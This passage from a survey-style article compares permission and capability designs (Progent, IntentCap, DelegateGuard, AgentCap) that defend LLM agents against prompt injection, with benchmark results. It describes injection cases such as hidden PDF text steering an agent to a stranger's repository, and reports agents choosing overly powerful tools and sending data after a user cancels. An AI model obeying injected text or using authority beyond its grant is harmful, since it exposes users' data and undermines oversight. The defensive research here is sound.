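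Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found a larger loss in task completion. Progent completed 68.0% of tasks without attacks and 59.6% under attack, compared with about 81% and 73.6% for an unprotected agent. The LLM's policy often allowed only the values the LLM had predicted, so it blocked legitimate calls with other values. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have a competing design, but they used Progent's published software and measured the loss against the same unprotected agent.

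Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless and that the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. It doesn't prevent an attacker from influencing a choice within the permitted calls, for example by steering the agent to one of several suitable hotels.

### IntentCap: one grant from creation to expiry

Progent's rules restrict which values a call may contain. IntentCap also restricts where each value may come from. The user supplies the goal, the files to use, the permitted destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, and the tool's description supplies the form of the call. Documents and tool results can supply only content.

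Zheng and colleagues call their grants leases. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a certain GitHub repository. The lease for the issue goes through these stages:

1. An LLM drafts the lease. It copies the repository's name from the user's message and records which words it copied.
2. The checker compares the draft with the user's request, which sets the upper limit. The lease covers one issue in that repository and nothing else. If the agent hands this step to another agent, that agent's lease must be narrower still.
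3. When the agent calls the tool, the checker confirms that the repository's name came from the user. The text of the issue may come from the PDFs. The call goes ahead.
4. Suppose hidden text in a PDF had led the LLM to draft a lease for a stranger's repository. The checker would find no such name in the user's message and would refuse.
5. The lease expires on first use, so the agent cannot open a second issue with it.

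The rule also catches accidental mistakes. If an agent misread a table heading as the repository's name, the checker would refuse the resulting call for the same reason.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four benchmarks. It accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that it should have refused, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. Knowing where a value came from therefore provided most of the protection in this test.

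They left measuring attack success with a complete working agent to future work and give no task-completion rate for one. The replay shows that the checker applies its rules correctly, but not whether an LLM would draft usable leases for unfamiliar requests or how often a user would have to step in.

The design also depends on labeling each source correctly. A document the user pastes into a message is hard to label, because the user sent it but someone else wrote it. The prototype does not let such text choose a destination or grant an approval. This is safer than trusting the whole request, as CaMeL does, but it could block a user who pastes in a colleague's note to specify the right repository.

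### DelegateGuard: a grant can only be as good as the first one

Under DelegateGuard's rule, each agent may pass on no more authority than it has, but the rule does not specify who decides how much the first agent gets. Tran-Truong and colleagues assign that decision to a trusted component. To test what happens when this component makes a mistake, they changed the starting grant and repeated their 45 attacks and 45 legitimate tasks.

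| Starting grant | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One outside destination added | 30 | 0 |
| One unneeded operation added | 0 | 0 |
| Permission to transmit left out | 0 | 45 |

The monitor worked correctly in every row. Adding a single destination for convenience let two thirds of the attacks through without affecting any legitimate task, so nobody would have had a reason to complain, whereas the missing permission stopped all the work immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is based on this asymmetry.

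The researchers also ran complete workflows with scripted agents. The monitor reduced the share of attacks that leaked data from 73% to 20%, and the agents completed every legitimate task with and without it. In both this test and the earlier one with a live model, all the remaining leaks were in code review, where the agent has to post comments that outsiders can read.

A plain list of permitted destinations also reduced leaks to 20%, so the more elaborate grants gave no advantage on that measure. The grants did help in ten further cases, where DelegateGuard refused transfers that the list allowed. In five of these, an agent tried to send data after the user had canceled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. A filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but the agents then completed only 20% of their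 tasks.

DelegateGuard relies on correct data labels from the connectors to mail, code and other services. Every tool call, message between agents and write to shared memory must also go through the monitor. The prototype's grants have no time limit, though Tran-Truong and colleagues note that a developer could add one.

### AgentCap: signed tokens under a policy written in advance

In AgentCap, a person rather than an LLM writes the rules, describing in advance what each tool may do. The software issues a signed token when a call meets the conditions. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking policy, a token for a payment lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the recipient must have some support in trusted information, such as the user's request. If a stranger's account number appears only in a transaction record, the software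 refuses the payment.

An agent can give another agent a token for the same action and resource, with no more uses or time than its own token allows. Before the tool runs, a separate gateway checks the token and any chain of delegation behind it.

The table gives results without and with AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests. The last column shows how far completion fell when there was no attack.

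| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, then 5.1% | 73.6%, then 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, then 0.0% | 75.7%, then 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, then 8.6% | 74.1%, then 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, then 0.0% | 73.0%, then 65.4% | 5.9 points |

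Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the reductions in attack success are too large for that. They wrote the policies from the tools' descriptions and the benchmarks' user tasks, and did not change them after seeing results. Having the list of tasks was still an advantage, because a real assistant receives requests that nobody has listed. A policy written without such a list would probably block more legitimate work.

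Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o were meant only to change the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others succeeded because the policy had gaps, even though the software enforced it. These attacks used values that the policy did not protect, or that came from a field nobody had marked as untrusted.

AgentCap also requires the model to state a purpose for each call, such as paying a bill. The policy lists the permitted purposes, but a hijacked model can choose any of them, whatever the user asked for, so protection depends on the other conditions. But if the user has named a supplier while asking about an old invoice, the rule on recipients might not stop a payment to that supplier.

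Refused calls also lower an agent's trust score. By default, the agent loses permission to write after two refusals and all its tokens after three. This contains an agent that keeps attempting unauthorized calls, but it also lets an attacker stop the agent's work by provoking three refusals.

### Unforgeability, narrowing and revocation

Unforgeability carries over well because it needs no judgment about language. AgentCap signs its tokens, and DelegateGuard keeps its grants in a table that the model cannot change. Dantuluri and Sundi built a small system with signed tokens and tried 200,000 forgeries, and it rejected them all. A stolen token did work when the thief could also present the identity of the token's agent. Progent has no token to forge because its policy stays outside the model. But an agent can still bypass any of these checks with a stray credential like the one at PocketOS.

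Hardy's capability also joined a file's name to the permission to use it, and the new designs do this only in part. IntentCap comes close because its lease includes the repository's name. AgentCap's payment token covers transfers from the account in general, and the model supplies the recipient separately. Hardy's compiler went wrong because the name and the permission were separate in this way, so AgentCap needs its rule about trusted recipients to prevent the same error.

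Narrowing works in all four designs because code can check whether one set of permissions lies within another. It guarantees only that a grant is no broader than the one before it. The attacks that DelegateGuard let through after someone added a destination did not break this rule.

Revoking access stops later tool calls. When a user revokes a grant, DelegateGuard also cancels every grant below it. AgentCap's tokens expire within seconds. Neither design can erase information already in the model's prompt, so an agent that loses access to a confidential file can still repeat the file's contents through another tool.

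Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that an agent's session keep a record of what it has touched, even after the permission has ended. One rule forbids combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to communicate outside or change something. Further permissions become more expensive as the session gets closer to that combination. The multiplier is:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session has reached. With one of the three elements, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third however much budget the agent has. Each charge comes out of a budget that refills over time, and the agent can save budget by giving up permissions it no longer needs. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether this would make agents choose less authority, and they point out that a model might ignore the charges or save budget by leaving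 the task unfinished.

### When a model helps to decide the minimum

Mellafe Zuvic objects to any design in which a model writes its own limits, because an injection that corrupts the tool call could corrupt the limit too. He would exclude model output even from policies written in advance. Progent avoids part of this problem by having the LLM write the first policy before it reads untrusted text, but later expansions of that policy are safe only if the approver recognizes the bad ones. IntentCap is less exposed because its checker accepts a destination only if the user supplied it.

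Even without an attacker, models often misjudge which permissions a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 100 requests at a fictional company, with 15 possible permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of cases and omitted a necessary one in 11%. A much smaller model that Noyan trained for the job granted too much in 23% and too little in 21%. He had decided beforehand that a usable system should omit a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of cases and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

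Setting permissions by task was still far better than setting them by role. Limiting each request to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of all permissions, weighted by risk. Adding the trained model's choice raised this to 84.4%, although that figure includes necessary permissions that the model removed by mistake. Larger models might do better, but some requests are too vague for anyone to work out the minimum permissions they need. "Deal with this invoice", for example, could mean filing it, disputing it or paying it.

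Agents also tend to use more authority than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The study tried instructing agents to prefer weaker tools and proposed training them to do so. An agent that chooses overly powerful tools would be a poor judge of how little authority it needs, but training it to prefer weaker ones would reduce the damage it could do when someone else had set its limits too high.

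When a model wrongly leaves out a permission, the task either stops or triggers a request for approval. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that users of one coding agent approved 93% of such requests, though most of the requests may have been legitimate. Developers could reduce the number of requests by granting more permissions at the start, but this would lose some of the protection of granting permissions separately for each task.
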